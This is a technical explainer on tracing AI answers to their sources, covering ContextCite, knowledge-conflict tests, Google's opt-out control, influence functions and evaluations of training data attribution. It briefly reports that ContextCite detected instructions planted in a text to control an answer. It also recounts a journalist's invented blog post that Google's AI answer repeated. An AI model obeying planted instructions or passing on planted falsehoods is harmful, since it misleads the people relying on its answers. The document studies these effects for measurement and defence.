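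3. Calculate p, the probability that the model would produce the original answer from what is left. The model doesn't have to write a new answer.
4. Convert p to log(p / (1 − p)). A probability has to stay between 0 and 1, but this number can take any value, which suits a linear model better.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with new random selections, and fit a linear model to the results:

log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + Σ wᵢvᵢ

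The weight wᵢ is the contribution of sentence i, and b is the model's estimate for an empty context. The fitting method, LASSO, penalizes large weights, which pushes most of them to exactly zero.

In one example, 32 runs were enough for a text of 98 sentences. Ordinary regression can't estimate 98 separate weights from 32 results, but LASSO can, because usually only a few sentences affect any given statement.

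To test the method, Cohen-Wang and colleagues removed the sentences with the highest weights and measured how far the probability of the original answer fell. They used two small open models and up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat several alternatives, including removing sentences one at a time. When attackers had planted hidden instructions in a text to control the answer, ContextCite ranked the planted text as the most influential source over 95% of the time.

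An auditor can't use ContextCite on a consumer app such as ChatGPT, because the method requires control over the context window and access to the exact probability of a given answer. The auditor could run an open model on the same pages, but the result would only describe the open model.

### Two copies in a linear model

The linear model assumes that each source adds the same amount whichever other sources are present, which is false for duplicates. Suppose the context contains two copies of a news article, and the model gives the original answer with 90% probability if it has at least one copy and 10% if it has neither. On the converted scale, these are 2.2 and −2.2. The four combinations of copies are equally likely, and without the LASSO penalty the best fit is b = −1.1 with a weight of 2.2 for each copy.

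| Copies in the context | Actual probability | Linear model's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | 25% |
| One | 90% | 75% |
| Both | 90% | 96% |

Removing one copy doesn't change the probability, but the linear model predicts a drop from 96% to 75%. Like the Shapley values for two copies, the model's equal weights divide the credit but don't predict the effect of removing one.

With m copies, each weight is 4.4 / 2^(m − 1), so it halves with each added copy and is less than 0.01 for ten copies. The answer changes only when all ten are deleted. A random selection does this once in 1,024 runs on average, so a set of 32 runs has about a 3% chance of including such a case. LASSO would probably set all ten weights to zero.

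Cohen-Wang and colleagues interpret an answer with no influential sources as a sign that the model used knowledge from training. A widely syndicated news story could produce the same result, even if the model knew nothing about it from training. An auditor can avoid this mistake by treating all copies of the story as one source and by running the model once with an empty context.

### When a page and the model disagree

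Researchers can test whether a model follows a page or its parametric knowledge by making the two conflict. Wallat and colleagues treat such knowledge conflicts as a separate field from citations, but their account of faithfulness implies a similar experiment. If someone changes the relevant information on the cited page, a faithful model should change its answer or base the old answer on something else.

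Suppose an auditor edits an astronomy page so that it gives the moon's diameter as 4,000 kilometers instead of 3,475. The results could look like this:

| What the model receives | A model that knows the figure | A model that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| No page | 3,475 | A guess or no answer |
| The real page | 3,475 | 3,475 |
| The altered page | 3,475 or 4,000 | Probably 4,000 |

If the model that knows the figure answers "4,000", the page can override its weights. But the model's original answer didn't rely on the page, because it would have answered "3,475" anyway. An auditor who only altered pages would therefore conclude that the model relied on the page, even though removing the page wouldn't have changed the answer. If the same model sticks to 3,475, it may have ignored the page, or it may have read the page and rejected an implausible number. The auditor needs all three rows to tell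 what happened.

Outsiders can't edit the pages Google retrieves from other people's sites, but they can publish their own. According to the Miami Herald reprint, Thomas Germain, who co-hosts a BBC podcast, wrote a blog post about a hot-dog-eating championship that had never taken place and put himself at the top of its list of tech journalists. A day later, Google's AI answer put him first and mentioned the championship. Google's model couldn't have learned about an invented event from earlier reports, so the answer must have relied on the post or a copy of it. The post could easily influence the answer because the model had no knowledge that contradicted it.

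The same article describes an AI Overview that contradicted a website it linked to. Someone asked when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame. The answer said there was no record of him entering, but linked to the organisation's website, which lists him. The model may have relied on its own knowledge instead of the page, or the passage with Ma's name may never have reached the context window.

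### When a site withdraws

Google's new opt-out control gives outsiders a rare chance to study what happens when a live system loses a source. A site that opts out doesn't appear in AI Overviews or AI Mode, and Google doesn't use it to ground their answers. It stays in ordinary search results, and Google says the choice won't affect its ranking there. Google first offered the control to a limited number of site owners in the UK.

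The site's own citations will fall to zero however much or little its pages contributed, so the auditor has to compare what the answers say. Suppose a university's gardening service opts out. The auditor asks 200 questions that its pages cover, before and after, and checks each answer for a key fact, such as a ban on a certain weedkiller. The share of answers with the fact falls from 80% to 60%. For a comparison group of questions on subjects the service doesn't cover, the share falls from 75% to 70%. The usual estimate, called difference-in-differences, is:

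effect = (60% − 80%) − (70% − 75%) = −15 percentage points

This measures how much worse the answers get when Google can't use the service's pages but can use everything else. A small effect could mean that Google's systems never used the pages, or that they found good substitutes. It doesn't measure what the model learned from the service in training, since opting out leaves the weights unchanged. It also misses information that still reaches the answers through copies on other sites, and it can't predict what would happen if every gardening site opted out at once.

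The estimate assumes that both groups of questions would have changed equally if the service had stayed. That could fail if a Google model update affects gardening answers more than others. Publishers also choose when to leave, so an opt-out may coincide with other changes, such as a fall in traffic that prompted it or a paywall added in the same week. Google had to offer the control by December 3, 2026, so many sites may have opted out at about the same time, and the auditor would then measure their combined effect.

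The denominator can change too. If Google stops showing AI Overviews for some questions, an auditor who drops those questions is comparing different samples. Keeping them and recording that the answer is missing is safer.

A publisher could run a better test by opting out in randomly chosen weeks, although it would lose some traffic and Google's systems may take time to respond. Controls for single pages, which the CMA requires by early March 2027, would make randomized tests easier. A publisher could then withdraw a random half of its articles, and any change to Google's model would affect both halves alike. But Google might replace a withdrawn article with another from the same site, which would make the site's contribution look smaller than it is.

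## Influence functions and how they are computed

A site that opts out of Google's AI answers can still affect them if the model trained on its pages. To measure that effect, the developer has to work out how an answer would change if a given document had not been in the training data.

Retraining a model without a document would show directly how that document affects an answer, but doing this for each of a billion documents would take a billion training runs. An influence function instead estimates the effect from a single trained model. The technique comes from statistics, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted it to modern machine learning. It requires the model's weights and training documents, so outsiders can't use it on a commercial assistant.

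### The derivation

The loss L measures how badly a model predicts a text. For a language model, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the actual words, so a lower loss is better. Training looks for the weights θ that make the average loss over all n documents as small as possible:

J(θ) = (1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ)

The gradient of the loss, written ∇L, is a list with one number for each weight, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. At the minimum of J, every number in its gradient is zero, because otherwise a small change to the weights would reduce J. The Hessian, H, is a square table of how fast each number in the gradient of J changes as each weight changes. It describes how sharply the average loss curves upwards around the minimum.

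The derivation has five steps:

1. Give one document, z, a little extra weight, ε. Training now minimises J(θ) + ε L(z, θ). Setting ε to −1/n would remove the document entirely.
2. The gradient is zero at the new minimum too, so ∇J(θ) + ε ∇L(z, θ) = 0.
3. Differentiate this equation with respect to ε, at ε = 0. The result is H × (dθ/dε) + ∇L(z, θ) = 0, so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).
4. Multiply by −1/n to estimate how the weights would move if the document were absent: (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).
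5. Multiply by the gradient of the loss on the query q, which is the answer under investigation, to see how that move would affect it:

influence of z on q = (1/n) ∇L(q, θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

A document's influence score is the predicted rise in the loss on the answer if the document were absent. A positive score means the answer would be less probable without the document, so the document supported it. A negative score means the document made the answer less probable. Some papers use the opposite signs.

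Comparing the two gradients shows whether the document and the answer move the weights in similar directions. Koh and Liang describe the inverse Hessian as the "resistance" of the other training data. If many other documents keep the same weights from changing, removing one document has little effect.

### The mean of 2, 4 and 9

A simple example is a model whose only weight is its estimate θ, trained on the numbers 2, 4 and 9. If the loss on a number x is ½(θ − x)², the best estimate is the mean, 5. The gradient for the 9 is 5 − 9 = −4, and the Hessian is 1. The formula predicts that removing the 9 would shift the estimate by (1/3) × (−4) = −1.33. The actual shift is −2, because the mean of 2 and 4 is 3.

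The formula is wrong because it measures the effect of a tiny change in weight and extends it in a straight line. As the 9 loses weight, the 2 and the 4 make up more of the total, and each further reduction has a larger effect. For a mean, the formula divides by n where the correct answer divides by n − 1, so the error is large with three numbers and tiny with a million.

The same document can help with one query and hurt with another. Suppose the model must predict a 6. The gradient for the 6 is 5 − 6 = −1, so the influence of the 9 is (−1) × (−1.33) = +1.33. The 9 helped because it pulled the estimate up towards 6. If the model must predict a 3 instead, the influence is 2 × (−1.33) = −2.67, and the model would do better without the 9. The true changes in loss are +4 and −2, so the formula gets both signs right but underestimates the size of the first change and overestimates the size of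 the second.

### Removing more than one document

Now suppose the training data are 2, 4, 9 and 9, with a mean of 6.

| Removed | New mean | Actual shift | Shift by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 9 | 5 | −1 | −0.75 |
| Both 9s | 3 | −3 | −1.5 |

Removing either 9 alone has an effect of exactly −1, but adding the two effects gives −2, which is the wrong total for removing both. When only one 9 is removed, the other partly compensates for its loss. A better approximation of the leave-one-out effect therefore can't solve the problem.

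This matters for anyone who wants to know the effect of a whole website, because the usual methods add up the scores of its documents. Addition is convenient because one set of scores gives a prediction for every possible group of documents without computing new scores, as Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) explain in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*. But Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, found that the error from the straight-line approximation rose sharply as they removed more of the training data. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, predicted the effect of removing a random 1% almost perfectly, but their predictions were worse for 20%.

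A publisher's archive is probably a harder case than a random sample of the same size. Most documents in a random sample have similar ones left in the corpus, but a newspaper's articles about a local scandal may be the only ones on the subject, and they overlap heavily with each other.

### What the approximations replace

A model with 100 million weights is small by current standards, but its Hessian has 10¹⁶ entries, which would take up 40 petabytes at four bytes each. Inverting it would take on the order of 10²⁴ operations.

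Koh and Liang avoid writing out the table. For each query, they need only the product of the inverse Hessian and the query's gradient, which is a list the same length as the gradient. A program can approximate this list by repeated multiplication and then compare it with each training document's gradient.

The document gradients are also hard to store, because each has as many numbers as the model has weights. For this small model, the gradients of a billion documents would fill 400 petabytes. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) therefore compresses each gradient into a much shorter list by random projection, which roughly preserves the comparisons between gradients. The paper tests three methods that replace the Hessian in different ways, and an extension of one of them, EK-FAC.

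| Method | Used instead of the Hessian | Extra passes over the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | Nothing | 0 |
| TrackStar | A table of which gradient directions are common | 1 |
| K-FAC | Two small tables for each layer of the network | 1 |
| EK-FAC | The same, with corrected strengths | 2 |

Gradient similarity measures only whether the document and the answer push the model's weights in the same direction. It leaves out the inverse Hessian, which can change whether a training example appears to help or harm. Koh and Liang trained a simple model to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. Every training image of a 7 seemed to help the model recognise a certain 7 until they included the inverse Hessian, which showed that many of those images did harm.

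TrackStar gives less weight to directions that appear in very many gradients, which would otherwise dominate every score. It estimates these directions from the compressed gradients of both the training documents and the queries. The resulting matrix is only loosely related to the Hessian.

K-FAC stays closer to the Hessian, but it treats each layer separately and assumes that a layer's inputs are independent of the error signals sent back to its outputs during training. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of the Hessian has 10¹² entries. K-FAC replaces these with two matrices of a million entries each. EK-FAC then re-estimates the curvature in each direction.

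Sindlinger and colleagues found that this correction hardly changed the results, with a correlation of at least 0.97 between the K-FAC and EK-FAC rankings. Changing how they processed the gradients had a larger effect. When they processed queries in batches with simplified query gradients, instead of compressing every document's gradient, the correlation with the other rankings was only 0.20 to 0.75. They tested this on just 16 pairs of queries for each type of grammar they studied, but it suggests that two teams could both report "K-FAC scores" and identify different documents as influential.

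All of these methods need a gradient for every document they score. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) reports that an influence function with EK-FAC took 1,161 seconds for 1,000 training examples. At that rate, a billion examples would take about 37 years on the same hardware. The paper's fastest shortcut took 57 seconds because it skips gradients and checks how strongly each example activates a chosen direction inside the model, such as one associated with "evil" replies.

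### Tracing the training run

The influence formula uses only the final weights, so it ignores the order of the training documents, which can matter a great deal. Suppose the one-weight model starts at 0 and trains on each number once, moving its estimate halfway towards that number.

| Order | Estimate after each step | Final estimate without the 9 | Effect of removing the 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 9 | 1, 2.5, 5.75 | 2.5 | −3.25 |
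| 9, 4, 2 | 4.5, 4.25, 3.125 | 2 | −1.125 |

The 9 has almost three times the effect when it comes last, because no later step wears it away. Methods known as unrolled differentiation follow a document's effect through the rest of training. If the model read document z at step t, leaving it out of that step would change the final weights by about:

η × Π (I − ηHₛ) × ∇L(z, θₜ)

η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, and I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. Hₛ is the Hessian at a later step s, and the product runs over all the later steps. In the example, η is 0.5 and each later step halves the effect. When the 9 comes first, the result is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × (0 − 9) = −1.125, which is exact, but for a neural network the formula gives only an approximation.

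The full calculation needs the weights from every step of training. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduced SOURCE, a method that divides the run into segments and treats the gradients and curvature as statistically stable within each one. In the paper's experiments, SOURCE needed only six saved copies of the model. It can also handle training in stages, such as a general corpus followed by sample conversations, whereas the ordinary influence function treats all the data as a single dataset.

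MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom's method, calculates the influence exactly. It fixes the model's starting weights and the order of the data, then works backwards from the last training step to the first, adding up each document's contribution. The result is the exact effect of a tiny change in a document's weight in training, so MAGIC would still give −1.33 for the 9 if the one-weight model trained until it reached the mean.

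MAGIC needs a separate pass for each answer, which takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. If a language model cost $10 million to train, tracing one answer would cost $30 million to $50 million. For one test image and a small image classifier, MAGIC took 15 minutes on one graphics processor, and EK-FAC took at least 20 times as long. But MAGIC's compute grows in proportion to the number of queries, while EK-FAC's hardly grows. Chen and colleagues reduce the number of passes by tracing weighted combinations of many queries and estimating the individual scores from the results. The largest language model they tried had 92 million weights.

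MAGIC also requires training to be smooth, so that a tiny change in a document's weight doesn't make the influence change sharply. Many standard training set-ups fail this condition, and *MathaMAGICal* (2026) also finds that whether the scores are valid depends on the training recipe. Ilyas and Engstrom found that starting to trace after a few hundred steps often helps, but documents used in training before that point then get no score.

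Other trajectory methods can make the more basic mistake of assuming the wrong training algorithm. Most of their formulas are for plain gradient descent, which uses the same learning rate for every weight, but developers normally use AdamW, which adjusts the step for each weight according to earlier gradients. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, rewrote the formula for AdamW. For GPT-2, an older language model, this raised the correlation between the estimated and true effects from 0.37 to 0.73 at one learning rate. Their largest relative improvement, 500%, was a rise from 0.015 to 0.090, which is still close to useless.

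Deng and colleagues also found that the errors grow with the learning rate and with the number of training steps left. Scores for documents used early in training are therefore the least reliable.

### A network is not at a minimum

The derivation assumes that training reached a single point where the loss is lowest. Koh and Liang showed that the formula works very well for a simple model that meets this condition, but neural networks don't meet it. Developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, and many different sets of weights can fit the data equally well. *Steering by Influence* (2026) explains that the Hessian may then have no inverse, which would leave the formula undefined.

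If a model's estimate is the sum of two weights, a and b, then weights of 1 and 4 fit the numbers 2, 4 and 9 just as well as 2 and 3 do. Because the fit depends only on the sum, the data can't determine how removing the 9 would change each weight.

Researchers usually replace the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix, which leaves out the part of the curvature that can be negative. They also add a positive number λ, called damping, to each diagonal entry so that the matrix always has an inverse. In the one-weight model, damping changes the predicted shift from −1.33 to −1.33 / (1 + λ), which is −0.67 when λ = 1. In a large model, damping can also change which documents score highest, because it has the most effect in directions where the curvature is low.

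In their 2022 paper, Bae and colleagues worked out what the repaired formula estimates. They call it the proximal Bregman response function. It is the set of weights that minimises:

(1/n) Σ D(new prediction, old prediction) − (1/n) L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θₛ‖²

D measures how much the model's prediction for each training example has changed, and θₛ is the model's weights at the end of training. The formula describes the trained model after it has been adjusted to predict document z less well, while keeping its other predictions and its weights close to what they were. This is different from a model trained without z.

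Bae and colleagues tested both interpretations on five small networks that classify handwritten digits, removing 20 training examples one at a time. The correlation between the influence scores and the results of retraining from scratch ranged from −0.55 to 0.45, though with only 20 examples, most of these figures are hard to distinguish from zero. The correlation with the new target ranged from 0.81 to 0.99. They conclude that influence functions accurately estimate something other than the effect of retraining from scratch.

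They also argue that retraining can be a poor standard. Suppose training on 2, 4 and 9 stopped early, at an estimate of 4. Retraining to the end without the 9 gives 3, a shift of −1. But finishing the original training would have raised the estimate to 5, so the −1 combines a rise of 1 from the extra training with a fall of 2 from removing the 9.

That is a good defence for an engineer looking for mislabelled examples, who needs to find suspicious documents and doesn't much care how a retrained model would behave. It doesn't help a publisher who asks what the model would be like if it were retrained without the publisher's articles. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) uses the same repairs on language models, so its scores also describe changes to a finished model.

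### Retraining is random

Even retraining doesn't give one correct answer. Training normally starts from random weights and processes the documents in random order, so two runs on the same corpus produce different models. A leave-one-out comparison between one run with the document and one without it mixes the document's effect with random variation between runs.

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) defines a document's influence as the difference between the distribution of models trained with the document and the distribution of models trained without it. Removing a document might change the average result, or it might make the results more variable while barely changing the average. In one of the paper's examples, removing the point with the largest effect on the distribution sharply increased the model's uncertainty but only slightly moved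 its average prediction. A score based on averages would have ranked a different point first.

They use this to defend influence functions against the criticism that they can't predict leave-one-out retraining, which they call "not broken, just noisy". The noise can be much larger than the effect of one document. Suppose the loss on an answer varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a document changes its average by 0.001. To make that difference twice its standard error, a researcher would need about 80,000 runs with the document and 80,000 without it. A low correlation based on a few runs is therefore only weak evidence against the influence scores, though it doesn't support them.

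Mlodozeniec and colleagues also prove that unrolled differentiation approaches the influence formula if training continues long enough, even when the loss has many minima. In a small test with a model that predicted the strength of concrete, the correlation between the two rose to about 0.9. The proof assumes that the learning rate shrinks towards zero and that the weights settle at a local minimum. It also leaves out changes in directions where the loss is flat, though these barely affected the predictions in their test. A developer who stops training early doesn't meet these conditions, so the theorem gives limited reassurance about large language models.

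Ilyas and Engstrom deal with randomness in training by measuring a document's influence on one particular model. Their method, MAGIC, holds the starting weights and data order fixed, so that only the document's inclusion varies. This suits someone investigating an answer that an assistant has already given. A publisher negotiating over the training of future models needs the average influence over many runs, since nobody knows what the random choices in the developer's next run will be.

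### Why the scores don't make a percentage

At an exact minimum of the training loss, the influence scores for an answer add up to zero across the whole corpus. A developer who has calculated every score therefore can't find the percentage of the answer that came from each website by adding up the site's scores and dividing by the corpus total.

The influence formula estimates the effect of small changes, and it can't be used to divide up everything the model learned. For example, the numbers 2, 4 and 9 have gradients of 3, 1 and −4, which add up to zero because the model is at the minimum of its loss. The predicted shifts from removing each number are +1, +0.33 and −1.33, which also add up to zero. Taken literally, the formula therefore predicts that deleting the whole corpus would change nothing.

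Real networks aren't at an exact minimum, but Chen and colleagues found that the positive and negative scores for each query in their experiments nearly cancelled out. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) subtracts the average score from every score, so the positive and negative scores cancel exactly.

To get a usable percentage, the developer has to choose another denominator. Suppose three sites make up the corpus, and their documents have these scores for one answer:

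| Site | Positive scores | Negative scores | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia | +50 | −40 | +10 |
| Newspaper | +20 | −5 | +15 |
| Forum | +30 | −54 | −24 |
| Total | +100 | −99 | +1 |

Each of the following calculations gives shares that add up to 100%:

| Calculation | Encyclopedia | Newspaper | Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net score / total net score | 1,000% | 1,500% | −2,400% |
| Positive scores / all positive scores | 50% | 20% | 30% |
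| Scores without their signs / total without signs | 45% | 13% | 42% |
| Positive net score / sum of positive net scores | 40% | 60% | 0% |

The newspaper's share could be 13%, 20%, 60% or 1,500%, and the derivation gives no reason to prefer any of these figures. Counting only positive scores ignores the documents that made the answer less likely. Using absolute values counts those documents as if they had made the answer more likely. Using net scores for each site makes the result depend on whether two sites with the same owner count as one.

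Berdoz and colleagues use a method that works in the opposite direction. They adjust a trained model slightly towards and away from a generated text, then rank training documents by how much the loss on each one differs between the two versions. They ignore the sign of the difference because, they argue, influence on open-ended writing doesn't run only one way. Ignoring the sign is reasonable for finding documents worth reading, but it would be hard to justify as a basis for paying their authors.

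The size of the pieces being scored also affects a total that ignores signs. Suppose one half of an article scores +3 and the other half scores −3. The article adds 0 to that total if it is scored as one document, but 6 if its halves are scored separately. Berdoz and colleagues divide their training text into overlapping blocks, so most passages count twice.

Sindlinger and colleagues also rescale every gradient to the same length, which stops a few documents with very large gradients from dominating. Each score then measures how closely the directions of two gradients match, from −1 to 1, and no longer estimates a change in loss. Adding up a website's scores therefore gives a number with no clear meaning.

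A developer could avoid the denominator by reporting the predicted effect of removing specific documents. For example, removing all of the newspaper's articles might raise the total loss on an answer by 0.69, which would make that exact wording half as likely. This still wouldn't measure reliance, because the model might give the same information in other words. Kowal and colleagues instead measure the effect on a concept inside the model, so a document's score depends on which concept the developer chooses.

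## How well training data attribution works on language models

Influence scores are estimates, and researchers have checked them in two main ways. One is to read the highest-scoring passages and judge whether they relate to the model's answer. The other, which takes much more computation, is to remove those passages, retrain the model and see whether its behavior changes.

Most early checks needed little compute, and their results, which Sindlinger and colleagues summarise, were discouraging. In 2023, Grosse and colleagues were the first to apply influence functions to large language models, and they found that the scores mostly reflected wording and other surface features rather than meaning. Chang and colleagues tested how well their method, TrackStar, could find training passages that state a given fact. It did worse than BM25, a standard keyword search that ranks passages by how many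 of the query's words they contain and gives rare words more weight. Ruis and colleagues used EK-FAC on models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and documents supporting the fact in question were among the 500 highest-scoring in only 30–55% of cases.

These fact-finding tests treat a passage that states the fact as the right answer, so they measure whether a method finds text that supports the fact. But the model might have learned the fact from other passages or be able to guess it, in which case a method could be correct to give the passage a low score. Researchers can't tell whether a method has failed until they know which text the model needed.

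### Hiding a fact from the model

Sindlinger and colleagues designed an experiment to find this out:

1. Choose a property, such as a rule of grammar or the fact that Warsaw is the capital of Poland. Filter out the training sentences that contain it.
2. Train one model on the full corpus and another on the filtered corpus.
3. Keep only the test cases that the first model gets right and the second gets wrong.
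4. For each of these cases, rank the training sentences by influence and count how many of the top ten have the property. This share is called precision at ten.

The ranking uses the difference between two influence scores. For example, it takes a training sentence's influence on "The boy hurt himself" and subtracts that sentence's influence on "The boy hurt herself". The difference should mostly reflect the choice of pronoun.

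The models were small, with at most 356 million parameters, and trained on up to 5.6 billion word fragments from Common Corpus, a collection of openly licensed text. These are the results for grammar with the largest training set.

| Grammar tested | Test cases | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 69 | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
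| "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore" | 33 | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | 191 | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| "The boy hurt himself", not "herself" | 354 | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |

K-FAC did best on all four. The paper calls gradient similarity consistently the weakest, but it beat TrackStar easily on questions.

Keyword search scored 100% on "himself" and "herself" because the filter for that rule only looked for such pronouns. K-FAC also relied heavily on exact words for this rule. Of the relevant sentences it found, 96% had the same pronoun as the test sentence.

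Some of the misses may be errors in the filters. In a check of 100 sentences, 38% of those the question filter picked out didn't have the construction, and the filter missed 38% of those that did, so even a perfect attribution method would not get a full score.

To test attribution of facts, Sindlinger and colleagues also trained a model on the English Wikipedia. Precision at ten was at most 35% on Common Corpus and 26% on Wikipedia, with TrackStar slightly ahead of K-FAC. Both methods beat keyword search, but the ranking put keyword search at a disadvantage by subtracting the score for an incorrect sentence from the score for the correct one. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" differ only in the country, so the subtraction leaves a search for "France". Keyword search did much better when it used the correct sentence alone.

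### What the other sentences were

For the Wikipedia model, only 19% of K-FAC's top ten sentences contained both parts of the fact, such as Paris and France. Another 66% contained just one. A few had a phrase such as "capital of" with a different country or no country.

For grammar, many of the sentences counted as misses were still relevant. A model could learn something about "The boy hurt himself" from "The boy hurt his knee", which also pairs "boy" with a masculine word. Such sentences may affect what the model learns, or they may only look as if they should.

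Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, tested attribution by retraining models. They studied 15 grammatical patterns in five small models trained on about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences. For each pattern, they set aside the sentences that directly contained it and selected the 60,000 others scored as most influential, about 2.5% of the corpus. They then trained new models without those 60,000 sentences and tested them on examples that had not been used in the scoring.

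For every pattern and every model, removing the evidence for a pattern lowered accuracy more than removing random sentences of the same length with similarly common words. The extra loss ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing sentences chosen by keyword search lowered accuracy less. Removing the evidence for one pattern lowered accuracy on that pattern by a median of 11.4 points and on other patterns by 0.3.

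This is the best evidence so far that high influence scores pick out text that matters. It also means precision at ten can be too harsh, because it counts this kind of indirect evidence as an error. But Dai and colleagues removed 60,000 sentences at a time, so their result doesn't show that the score of any one sentence is accurate.

### Most facts survived

Removing the sentences that stated a fact often didn't remove the fact from the model. Sindlinger and colleagues started with facts whose two parts appeared together in at least ten sentences, then removed the evidence for the facts that the full model had learned.

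| Corpus | Facts the full model knew | Also known by the filtered model | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Corpus | 113 | 61 (54%) | 52 (46%) |
| Wikipedia | 659 | 398 (60%) | 261 (40%) |

The precision figures for facts apply only to the last column, so treating them as the success rate for everything the model knows uses the wrong denominator.

The filter removed every sentence that named both parts of a fact. It also removed sentences that named only one part, unless that name appeared in 30,000 or more sentences. But a sentence such as "The country's capital is Paris" could remain, because it doesn't name France and Paris may be too common to remove. The model could also guess. If most people with Polish names in the corpus were born in Warsaw, Warsaw is a good guess for another person with a Polish name.

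When a fact survived, the model gave the same answer without the removed sentences. A keyword search that finds those sentences has found support for the answer, but they weren't necessary for it, so an influence method that ranks other sentences higher may be right. The removed sentences may still have made the correct answer more probable without changing which answer came first, or taught the model something that other sentences also taught it, as a second copy of a news article would.

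The filtered models also got some facts right that the full models had got wrong, 30 on Common Corpus and 158 on Wikipedia. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that filtering removed some sentences that favored wrong answers. With fewer sentences about Warsaw, for example, the model is less likely to name it as the capital of the Czech Republic. But the filtered and full models were also trained on their sentences in different orders, so some of the gains could be due to chance. If so, some of the losses probably are too, and no method could trace those losses to the removed sentences.

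The gains also hide how much the models forgot. The filtered model lost 46% of the facts the full model knew, but accuracy on Common Corpus fell by 3.7 percentage points, from 18.8% to 15.1%. The drop in accuracy is smaller because its denominator is all 601 facts in the test, most of which neither model knew, and because the 30 gains offset more than half of the 52 losses.

Other removal experiments give similar results. *Rewriting History* (2025) found that adding documents about a fact consistently helped models learn it, while removing them hindered learning but did not always prevent it. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) took a model trained on English and trained it further on Persian text. When every sentence linking the two parts of a fact was removed from the Persian text, the model scored 30.1% on a measure meant to exclude knowledge carried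 over from English. When every mention of the fact's subject was removed, it scored 24.4%, almost the same as the English model's 24.1% before any Persian training. Some of what the model learned about a fact must therefore have come from sentences that mentioned the subject without stating the fact.

### Ten sentences out of how many?

Scoring a whole corpus takes a lot of computation, so Sindlinger and colleagues scored a sample of Wikipedia's 195.6 million sentences. For each fact, they scored all the sentences they had removed for that fact, but only 5 million of the others. The relevant sentences were therefore compared with only about one in 39 of the other sentences.

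Suppose the top ten for a fact has three sentences that state it and seven from the 5 million. In the full corpus, about 7 × 39 = 273 other sentences would probably score as high as those seven. The three relevant sentences could be anywhere among them, so precision at ten could be much lower than 30%. The grammar tests largely avoid this problem because their sample kept the relevant and other sentences in their original proportions. Ruis and colleagues also scored only a sample, so how often a supporting document reached their top 500 depends partly on how many documents they left out.

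Smaller pools make the task easier still. *Influcoder* (Kachler, Sileo and Denis, 2026) reports a test in which methods searched 5,473 training examples for the ones that stated a fact. LESS, a gradient method, ranked 50% of the matching examples in its top 50, compared with 35% for keyword search. Those 50 places were almost 1% of the pool, whereas 50 sentences would be 0.00003% of Wikipedia.

The treatment of length also affects which sources rank highest. Because Sindlinger and colleagues rescaled every gradient to the same size, their scores favoured short fragments that mention a name, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Fragments without a main verb made up 22% of the top ten sentences for facts. A newspaper could therefore look more influential than an encyclopedia just because it starts every story with a place and a date.

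Sentence length also affects which facts or rules researchers decide a model knows. A longer sentence usually has a lower total probability, because each extra word fragment reduces it. The models split "himself" into two fragments but keep "herself" as one. When Sindlinger and colleagues corrected for length, the number of pronoun cases fell from 354 to 222 and K-FAC's precision rose from 30% to 46%. For "anymore" and similar words, cases fell from 33 to 8 and precision fell from 51% to 27.5%. These changes in precision came only from the choice of test cases, since the training data and attribution method were the same.

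A list of the top ten or top 500 also doesn't show how much influence lies outside it. Suppose ten documents each have a score of 1 and a million others each have a score of 0.001. The top ten account for 10 of the total 1,010, or about 1%. A website that owned five of them would have half of the list but perhaps 0.5% of the influence.

### Do the methods agree?

An auditor might trust several methods more if they all picked out the same documents. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned models, using 1,000 training documents for each. The methods fall into four families: those that compare gradients, those that compare the model's internal states, those that use a separate program to measure similarity of meaning, and those that count shared words.

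One of their tests measures how often one method's scores correctly predict which of two documents another method will rank higher. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Predictions were consistently more than 75% accurate only between methods in the same family. Between families, accuracy exceeded 65% only when one method was based on shared words and the other on similarity of meaning. The full rankings from gradient methods and meaning-based methods were negligibly correlated.

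Even methods in the same family can produce different rankings. Influence functions and simpler gradient comparisons did well on the prediction test, but their full rankings had almost no correlation. Schoenegger and Roth conclude that the methods may agree about pairs of documents while disagreeing about the whole list. Another possible explanation is the test's design, because it fits a separate formula for each query, and the formula can reverse the order. Two methods that ranked the documents in exactly opposite orders would therefore get a perfect score.

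The choice of method can therefore determine which websites look influential. Testing the methods against known answers doesn't settle which one to use. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that keyword search beats gradient methods on some benchmarks and loses to them on others.

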